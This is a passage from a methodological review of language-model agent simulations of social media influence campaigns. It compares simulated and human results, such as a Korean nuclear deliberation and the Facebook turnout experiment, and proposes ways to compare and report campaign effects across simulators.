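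The personas were also too much alike. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two survey respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same top two options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas matched on the same traits. In a campaign study, personas this similar might nearly all accept an argument or nearly all reject it.

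In the economics survey by Grief-Albert and colleagues, language models matched human opinion more closely when asked to predict the percentages directly than when they played individual respondents. When assistant versions of three models played respondents, between 37% and 46% of their answers would have had to change to match the human distribution. Spreading the answers equally over the four options would have required changing only 27%. When the same models predicted the percentages directly, the error fell to between 19% and 29%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14%.

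Base models did better at playing individuals, with errors of 25% to 27%. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, they beat the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also reproduced part of the pattern of differences between political, religious and income groups. The failure to match starting opinions may therefore come partly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

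### Responses to information and debate

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each of six models from real respondents' first-survey records, sampled to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each persona gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their view of the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, leaving out anyone undecided.

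| | Before information | After information | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The human panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. A forecast of no change would have predicted the human panel's shift in opinion better than any of the models did, both after the information and after the debate.

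A match at one moment is weak evidence, as the Qwen results show. After reading the summaries, the Qwen agents were only about 2 points from the real panel, but their support had fallen by almost 28 points while the panel's had risen by 2. A researcher with only the second survey would have counted the close match as a success.

In the first survey, where groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did much better than in the survey of 640 personas, perhaps because the profiles in the first survey included party affiliation. Even so, the average error for a group was between 10 and 32 points.

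The team also told agents how their real counterparts had answered the first survey. This moved the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take. When that side differed from the answer an agent had given after the summaries, the agent ended on the assigned side 88% to 100% of the time. Agreement with human data therefore has little value if the researchers put that data into the prompt.

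The models' answers may also reflect training data about the event, since all six had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction. Jang and colleagues repeated the test with an invented plant name and no date, and no model's results moved more than 2 points closer to the panel's. But removing the real names changed some answers a lot. For example, GPT-6-luna's initial support for resuming construction fell from 69.5% to 43.2%.

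The source of an argument also had a large effect. When GPT-6-sol agents read an argument against their position, 74.5% switched sides if it had no source, 33.5% if it came from an expert, and 18.1% if it came from another participant. This test has no human comparison, so it doesn't show which figure is realistic. But posts in a simulated feed usually have an author, and how the prompt describes that author could determine whether a campaign appears to work.

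The comparison with the panel isn't exact, because the panel's session included experts, moderators and time for questions and answers, while the agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. Some of the mismatch may come from that difference. But the difference can't explain why the same summaries changed support by −28 to +5 points depending on the model, so at least some of the models must mispredict how people would respond to them.

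### The Facebook voting experiment

The best-known human benchmark for a message spreading through a network is an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, published by Bond and colleagues in 2012. A message showing which friends had voted raised turnout, while a purely informational message had no detectable effect. Shirani and Bayati's *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* replicates this design with about 20,000 agents.

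Shirani and Bayati measure spillover, the effect on users through their contacts, by comparing three simulation runs. Nobody receives the social message in the first run, everybody receives it in the second, and 20%, then 40%, then 80% of users receive it in the third. The difference between users who did and did not receive the message in the third run gives an estimated direct effect of 3.9 percentage points. The difference between the first two runs is 5.6 points, and Shirani and Bayati attribute the remaining 1.7 points to spillover.

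| | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Spillover relative to direct effect | 4.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |

On Facebook, the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through contacts (spillover). The simulation reproduced the direction of both effects, but its direct effect was ten times as large, and its ratio of spillover to direct effect was less than a tenth of Facebook's. This is a serious discrepancy because researchers simulate a network, instead of surveying separate agents, largely to capture spillover.

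Shirani and Bayati suggest several reasons for the excess. Their agents saw the message over 30 simulated days, while Facebook users saw it on one. Agents have no competing demands on their attention, and they never meet offline, where friends may persuade each other to vote. These explanations are plausible but untested. Showing the message only on the last day would reveal how much of the excess comes from repetition.

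They also note that other mobilisation experiments increased turnout by about 1 to 10 points, which is consistent with the simulation. This range is too wide to be a demanding test, and neither is ranking the two messages correctly, since a coin toss would do that half the time. The models may also have learned from their training data that social pressure increases turnout. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model can reproduce known events from prior knowledge instead of generating them through the agents' interactions.

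### The 2022 Italian election

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used Twitter data from the 2022 Italian election to set the political coalitions, activity levels and typical toxicity of 100 agents. The study ran eight combinations of model, starting network and feed rule ten times each, with each run lasting 21 simulated days, and compared the agents' replies with the real ones.

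For each of the four coalitions, the team calculated the share of replies that went to members of the same coalition. The correlation between simulated and real shares was often high, with a median of 0.85 for the smaller model when feeds favoured followed accounts, but about 91% of the correlations were not statistically significant. With only four coalitions, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test could hardly show whether the simulated reply patterns resembled the real ones.

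Replies between different coalitions give twelve values per run, so a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant. The median correlations were 0.17 to 0.40, but about 34% were significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Some resemblance to the human data therefore seems real, but it may come from the coalition sizes, which the team copied from that data. The Right was the largest coalition, so it would attract many replies even if agents replied at random.

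The results for toxicity were worse. About 97% of the correlations for replies between coalitions were not significant, which is what unrelated data would produce. Composta and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the short simulations and conclude that such systems are far from ready to predict real interaction patterns quantitatively.

The team compared how opinions changed in the simulation, the most relevant part for a campaign study, with the Friedkin–Johnsen model rather than with data from people. Opinions moved towards neutral in both. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of recommendations for simulating collective behaviour, argues that agreement with a theoretical model is a useful first step but can't replace comparison with human data.

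### Has validation improved?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers available by March 2025 that used interacting language-model agents to simulate people. Fifteen relied solely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Twenty-two used only subjective methods for their primary validation. Most of the papers relied on a single run.

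Concern about the problem has grown since. The journal version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, appeared in November 2025. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) still describes a "validation crisis" and tests models against the behaviour of real users. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) give a similar warning in their title, *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues validation methods, from qualitative comparison to comparing simulated consumers' price sensitivity with survey data.

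None of this work repeats the count of 35 papers, so it's unclear whether the share with only subjective validation has fallen. The best individual studies have improved. Jang and colleagues, Shirani and Bayati, and Composta and colleagues publish human figures that their simulations failed to match. Campaign researchers such as Nasim and Fay have also made progress on repetition, but repetition doesn't replace a comparison with people.

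### Arguments for and against using simulations as evidence

In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues call social simulations with language models "a promising research method". Some successful replications support this view. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit that reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads others to follow. As in the Facebook replication, the simulated effect went in the right direction but was stronger than among people. Simulations may therefore help researchers decide which effects are worth testing on people, even if they can't predict how large those effects will be.

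Some uses of simulations don't require agents to resemble people closely. In a real network experiment, researchers can't observe the same population both with and without the message, so they don't know the true total effect. In the turnout simulation they know it was 5.6 points, and the standard comparison of treated and untreated users measured only 3.9. This shows that the method can miss spillover, whether or not the agents vote like Americans.

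Jang and colleagues suggest using agents to find arguments rather than to predict opinion. Over three rounds of debate, the average number of distinct reasons each GPT-6-sol agent had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and about three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. The team had no human benchmark for the range of arguments, so this use also needs validation.

Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical. They argue that older agent-based models could earn trust by being detailed enough to match real data closely, or simple enough to explain a general mechanism, as Schelling's model did for segregation. Language-model agents are hard to calibrate and too complex to provide a simple explanation, so they may offer neither advantage. Larooij and Törnberg do think that agents that use language could help researchers study narratives and shared social meanings, which numerical models leave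 out.

The blog post *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025) warns that researchers could easily overinterpret noise, but argues that predicting behaviour is valuable enough to justify working out a rigorous method. That seems reasonable, provided that researchers treat a simulated effect as a hypothesis until they have tested it on people.

### Why campaign effects are hard to check

Researchers can rarely check a simulated campaign against a real one whose effect has been measured. Real influence campaigns don't assign people to treatment and control groups. Their audiences are partly self-selected, so users who follow a campaign account may have agreed with it already. Few researchers will have surveyed those users before the campaign began, and nobody can observe what they would have believed without it.

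Running an experiment to fill this gap would often be unethical, so simulations are most attractive where human benchmarks are hardest to obtain.

The effects may also be too small to detect without a large sample. If turnout is around 50%, detecting a difference of 0.39 percentage points with 80% probability requires about 260,000 people in each group. Facebook could run such an experiment because it controlled the messages and had tens of millions of users. But its experiment tested open encouragement to vote, so a simulation that matched its results perfectly could still be wrong about a covert campaign to change people's opinions.

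Researchers can test parts of a campaign instead. They could show individual messages to informed volunteers, measure their opinions before and after, and compare the changes with those of agents reading the same messages. Burmester's judge was trained on human evidence of this kind, recorded changes of mind. Researchers could test spread by inviting volunteers to discuss a harmless claim on a small experimental network. In both experiments, they should record the simulation's predictions before collecting the human data, so that they can't tune the simulation to the results and the results can't be in the model's training data.

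## Comparing results across studies

The headline figures of three campaign studies measure different things, and the published data aren't enough to convert them fully to a common measure, so readers can't rank them. Buitrago López and colleagues report a reach above 0.90, Orlando and colleagues found the campaign's hashtag in up to 0.54 of original posts, and Olejnik and colleagues report a directional lift of 0.336.

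### Three studies side by side

| | Buitrago López and colleagues | Orlando and colleagues | Olejnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience agents | 550 to 1,000, if the 1,000 agents include campaign accounts | 40 | 10,000 |
| Campaign share of accounts | 4% to 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
| What chooses an audience agent's action | A table of probabilities | A random draw | The model |
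| Feed rule | Followed accounts only | Half followed accounts, half random | Followed accounts, search, trends and other discovery paths |
| Runs | 5 per setting | 3 per setting, 10 in the later version | 13 matched pairs per design |
| Run without a campaign | Yes, the 0% setting | No | Yes, one for each campaign run |
| Main outcome | Share of audience agents that read a campaign post; change in belief | Share of all posts with the hashtag | Change in stance score beyond the baseline |
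| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 |

The 0.90 is a share of agents, the 0.54 is a share of posts that probably includes the campaign's own, and the 0.336 is a number of points on a ten-point scale. The Murcia study and IO Factory both report reach, which was 0.494 in IO Factory, but the Murcia study counts opened posts and IO Factory counts recorded interactions. Their feed rules and campaign shares also differ, so the Murcia study's higher figure doesn't show that its campaign was better at reaching people.

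The word "baseline" can also mislead. Orlando and colleagues compare campaign accounts with an "organic agent baseline" made up of audience agents in the same runs. This is a fair way to show that campaign accounts write more alike than audience agents do, but it can't replace a run without a campaign, because the audience agents read campaign posts throughout.

### Converting adoption and reach

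Adoption figures need a denominator that contains only the audience's posts. If campaign accounts write a share *c* of all posts and put the hashtag in a share *h* of their own, then

audience share = (overall share − *c* × *h*) / (1 − *c*).

Suppose the campaign accounts in the hashtag experiment wrote a fifth of the original posts, in line with their share of accounts. If all their posts contained the hashtag, then about 0.28 of the audience's posts did in Common Goal and 0.43 in Collective Decision-Making. If only half of the campaign's posts contained it, the audience's shares would be about 0.40 and 0.55. The conversion therefore requires knowing *h*, the share of campaign posts with the hashtag, in each setting. Orlando and colleagues have released their code, so another team could rerun the experiment and count the audience's posts separately. Each step originally took about an hour,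 so one 50-step run would take about two days on similar hardware.

The next conversion subtracts what would have happened without the campaign. IO Factory's lift already does this. For the Murcia study, a reader can subtract the belief curve for the 0% setting from the campaign curves, although the campaign curves cover only agents that the campaign reached. The hashtag experiment has no baseline to subtract and would need a placebo hashtag to provide one.

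Reach needs a comparison with the reach expected from random following, which depends on the campaign's share of accounts and on *k*, the number of accounts each agent follows. To compare campaigns of different sizes, a reader can calculate how much of the remaining audience a campaign reached beyond this expectation:

excess reach = (observed reach − expected reach) / (1 − expected reach).

A value of 0 means the campaign did no better than random following, and 1 means it reached everyone. The table applies this formula to IO Factory and to the Murcia study's Counter-Narrative Reaction with 4% campaign accounts, using a reach of 0.90 for the latter.

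| Accounts each agent follows | Murcia study | IO Factory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.31 |

The Murcia campaign did much better than random following for all three values of *k*. IO Factory's campaign could have done better or worse than random following, depending on how many accounts its agents follow. The two columns still can't be used to rank the campaigns, because the studies define contact differently.

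Excess reach would be uninformative in the hashtag experiment because expected reach is practically 100% from the start. If a fifth of all posts come from the campaign and each feed shows 50 posts at random, an agent has about a one in 70,000 chance of seeing no campaign post in a single step.

### Effect per unit of campaign share

Dividing an effect by the campaign's share of accounts seems to make large and small campaigns comparable. For example, IO Factory's lift of 0.336 with 9% of accounts is about 0.037 per percentage point of campaign accounts.

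Dividing a campaign's effect by its size assumes that doubling the campaign doubles its effect, which is often wrong. If each agent follows ten accounts at random, a campaign with 4% of accounts would be expected to reach 34% of agents, or about 8 percentage points for each 1% of accounts. A campaign with 45% of accounts would be expected to reach 99.7%, or about 2 points for each 1%. The smaller campaign looks almost four times as efficient, even though agents choose whom to follow at random in both cases.

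The share of accounts is also a poor measure of effort because campaign accounts may post more often than audience agents. For example, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues set the activity of their persistent manipulators to the maximum. The average number of campaign exposures per audience agent would be a better denominator, but dividing by it still assumes that effects grow in proportion to exposure, so it is safest to compare campaigns at the same number of exposures.

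### Three ways to scale a stance shift

Studies measure stance on different scales, so a reader has to rescale the lifts before comparing them. The simplest method is to divide each lift by the range of its scale, which puts IO Factory's three lifts at 1.3% to 3.4%. But the result depends on how the researchers worded the ends of the scale. If 0 means "institutions are always corrupt" instead of "institutions are often corrupt", the same change in view covers a smaller part of the range.

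Another option is to divide the lift by the standard deviation between agents, which compares the shift with ordinary differences of opinion. Olejnik and colleagues report a baseline dispersion between agents of 1.906 in their first design and 3.865 in their second, but the label could mean a variance or a standard deviation. If the figures are variances, the lift is about 0.17 standard deviations for public institutions and 0.09 to 0.10 for the other two attitudes. If they are standard deviations, it is about 0.09 for public institutions and 0.07 for the other two. Scaling therefore reduces the lift for public institutions from 2.6 times the others to 1.8 times under the first reading, or 1.3 times under the second. The comparison is approximate because the first design has one dispersion figure for two attitudes.

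A reader can also divide the average lift by the standard deviation of the lift across matched pairs of runs. This scaled lift measures how consistent the campaign's effect was. Unlike a test statistic, it doesn't systematically grow as pairs are added, though the estimate becomes more precise. But a larger audience can increase the scaled lift, because random changes in individual agents average out. If the variation between runs came only from independent noise in each agent, going from 100 to 10,000 agents would make the scaled lift ten times as large. Agents influence one another, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

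In the following invented example, the three methods give three different answers.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Stance scale | 0 to 10 | −1 to 1 |
| Lift | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation between agents | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the lift between pairs of runs | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Lift as a share of the range | 4% | 3% |
| Lift in standard deviations between agents | 0.20 | 0.60 |
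| Lift in standard deviations between pairs | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Campaign A moved its audience further along the scale than Campaign B did, but B's effect looks three times as strong as A's relative to the differences between agents. The two effects are equally consistent across runs.

Campaign B's score of 0.60 is high because its agents are unusually uniform. The standard deviation between them is 5% of the scale's range, compared with 20% for Campaign A. If Campaign B's agents had varied as much as Campaign A's, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the same lift would have scored 0.15, below Campaign A's 0.20.

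Dividing an effect by the spread of responses is likely to exaggerate it in studies of language-model agents, because the agents tend to be too much alike, as in the Korean survey by Jang and colleagues. An increase of 0.5 standard deviations among such agents can therefore be a much smaller change than the same figure in a study of people. Audiences can also become less diverse during a run, so dividing by the spread at the end would make a late measurement look stronger than an early one. Researchers should divide by the spread measured before the campaign starts.

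Of the three, the share of the range is the best main figure because it isn't inflated when agents are uniform or audiences are large. Reporting both standard deviations next to it lets readers calculate the other two. None of these methods makes two stance instruments equivalent, so a 3% shift in a survey answer is still a different kind of result from a 3% shift in a score that an update rule calculates.

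### Which comparisons are sound

| Comparison | Sound? | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a campaign moved stance towards its goal | Yes | Each study has a matched baseline and enough runs to rule out chance |
| Which of two campaigns did better in one simulator | Yes | Both had the same topic, audience, model and measurement |
| How the effect changes as the campaign grows | Yes, in broad terms | Each study tested several campaign sizes, and the outcome had room to rise |
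| Size of reach, adoption or lift in different simulators | No | The numbers depend on the feed, model, instrument and settings |
| Size of a scaled lift in different simulators | No | Scaling changes the units but not the instrument |

The direction of an effect is the easiest result to compare across studies because dividing a lift by a positive number can't change its sign. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, show how to test a claim about direction. They simulated a market in which companies compete on AI benchmarks to find out whether keeping test questions private narrows the gap between a benchmark's score and users' satisfaction. The gap changed in the same direction for 12 of 13 benchmarks whether fixed rules or a language model made the companies' decisions. With the language model, three benchmarks' gaps widened in all ten runs. In a control that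 kept results private but left the scoring unchanged, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, as it would by chance.

The direction of an effect can still depend on the model. In a smaller comparison by Dave and colleagues, market concentration moved in opposite directions under the fixed rules and the language model. A positive lift in one simulator is a reason to expect one in another, but researchers need to test whether it occurs.

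Ranking campaigns within one simulator is also fairly safe, because they share the same feed and are measured with the same instrument. In the study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, the same method of placing manipulators worked best on both the Twitter and Reddit networks. The broader trends also held across three language models and three discussion topics, although the size and speed of the increase in polarisation varied between models. These results are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for any single estimate of its size.

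Two other rankings don't meet the conditions in the table. The campaign types in the Murcia study had different topics, and the attitudes in IO Factory had separate update rates.

Larger campaigns had larger effects both in the study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues and in the Murcia study's Narrative Release, but the outcomes are too different to compare how steeply the effects rose with campaign size. In the Murcia study's Counter-Narrative Reaction, reach was already close to its maximum at the smallest campaign size, so it had little room to rise.

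IO Factory and the hashtag experiment provide no evidence about campaign share, because each kept the same share in its larger version.

The size of an effect can vary greatly even within one simulator. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations with 64 to 4,096 agents, randomly varying seven design choices, and surveyed the agents every 250 steps. Of these choices, the language model affected the results most. Agents using a Qwen model trained further on social media posts changed their opinions almost four times as often as agents using the original model with a written persona (0.210 compared with 0.057). The effects of some other choices depended on the model or the number of agents.

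One of those choices resembles a small campaign. In some runs, a news account in the best-connected position posted stories that favoured one answer to a survey question. The account had no measurable effect on any outcome, but Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues could have missed a small effect because they used a strict significance threshold of 0.001 and the account was alone among at least 64 agents. Still, because the choice of model alone affects how often agents change their minds, a campaign's apparent strength could easily differ between two simulators.

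### One campaign in several simulators

A stronger comparison would run the same campaign in several simulators. The teams running them would first agree on the campaign's goal, the number of accounts and posts, the audience's personas and starting stances, and the follower graph. Each simulator would then run the campaign, a matched baseline and a placebo on the same set of models. Prewritten campaign messages would test how simulated audiences respond to identical content, while letting the campaign accounts write their own messages would test the whole system, including how well each model campaigns.

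The simulators would also need to use the same measurement instrument. Each could export the audience's posts and a list of what every agent had read. A separate program would then score all the posts with the same judge model and ask all the agents the same questions, with the same prompt and amount of context. With three simulators, three models and ten matched pairs of runs for each combination, one campaign would take 180 runs, plus 90 for the placebo.

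Suppose two campaigns go through this test, and Campaign A has the higher lift in all nine combinations, but its lift ranges from 2% to 15% of the scale. The results would strongly support ranking Campaign A first, but the range would be too wide to treat any one of the nine figures as the size of the effect.

When studies share an instrument, any bias in it affects all their results. Dave and colleagues make a similar point about their own simulation, where the fixed rules and the language model shared a scoring system, so agreement between the two couldn't show that the scoring was right. Researchers should therefore score part of the data with a second instrument.

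Teams also need to share their exact prompts, because a written description can lead to mistakes. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and choose between two letters. A pair gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. In the original paper, the model is told to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that instruction, seven of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the team told the model to answer as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, three times as fast.

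Six other variants, such as changing the format of the game history, gave between 6 and 11 runs out of 20, which chance could explain. Downes and colleagues' result shows that overlooking one instruction can change the outcome of a replication, but it doesn't show how sensitive the original game was, because they used a different model from the original study.

### Existing benchmarks and standards

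No benchmark yet appears to run one influence campaign across several simulators. Olejnik and colleagues list shared scenarios, with common definitions, seeds and reporting rules, as future work. In their preliminary runs, IO Factory worked with Gemma, Qwen and GLM models, but the choice of model may affect how specific the campaign's narratives are. Münker and colleagues offer a formal description of simulated social networks and benchmark data for posts and replies on X. These test whether agents communicate like real users, not whether a campaign succeeds.

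Reporting standards are more developed. *VISA* (2026) proposes a format for describing simulations so that software can reproduce them. It calls ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) the most widely adopted standard for agent-based models and cites evidence that many published descriptions remain incomplete. ODD predates language-model agents, so it has no place for prompts or for how software turns a model's reply into an action.

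ODD+LLM adds five blocks to the standard, covering the agent's memory and actions, its persona, the model's settings, each call to the model, and validation. In the validation block, researchers report the number of runs, the unit over which they calculate variance, the spread within the population and any controls. Downes and colleagues also checked whether 28 published simulations gave enough information to rebuild them. In 77% of them, it was unclear how the software builds prompts and reads replies, and no paper fully specified its main call to the model.

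This general standard is a good basis for campaign studies, but it doesn't specifically cover what counts as an exposure or whether the adoption rate includes the campaign's own posts.

### What to report

The following list combines items from ODD+LLM with the information that the conversions above require.

| What to report | What it lets a later reader do |
|---|---|
| Number of audience agents and campaign accounts, with the posts, re-shares and hashtag uses of each group | Calculate adoption among the audience only |
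| Number of accounts each agent follows, and the share of the audience that follows a campaign account at the start | Calculate expected reach |
| The feed rule, the event that counts as an exposure, and campaign exposures per audience agent | Check whether two reach figures measure the same thing, and compare campaigns at equal exposure |
| Exact version and settings of every model, including the judge | Identify differences that may come from the model |
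| Full prompts, personas and question wordings, the rule for reading replies, and how often it fails | Repeat the simulation and the survey |
| The outcome's formula, the ends of its scale and any update-rule settings | Express a lift as a share of the range, and see what the settings contribute |
| Average outcomes at the start and end of the campaign, baseline and placebo runs | Recalculate the lift and check for a ceiling |
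| Standard deviation between audience agents before the campaign | Detect unusually uniform agents |
| Results of every run, with its seed and matched partner | Calculate the variation between runs and test for significance |
| Results at several times and several campaign sizes | Compare how effects grow and fade |

Researchers already have most of this information in their logs and configuration files. Most of the numbers would fit in a table with one row per run, and publishing it would take little work compared with running the simulations.
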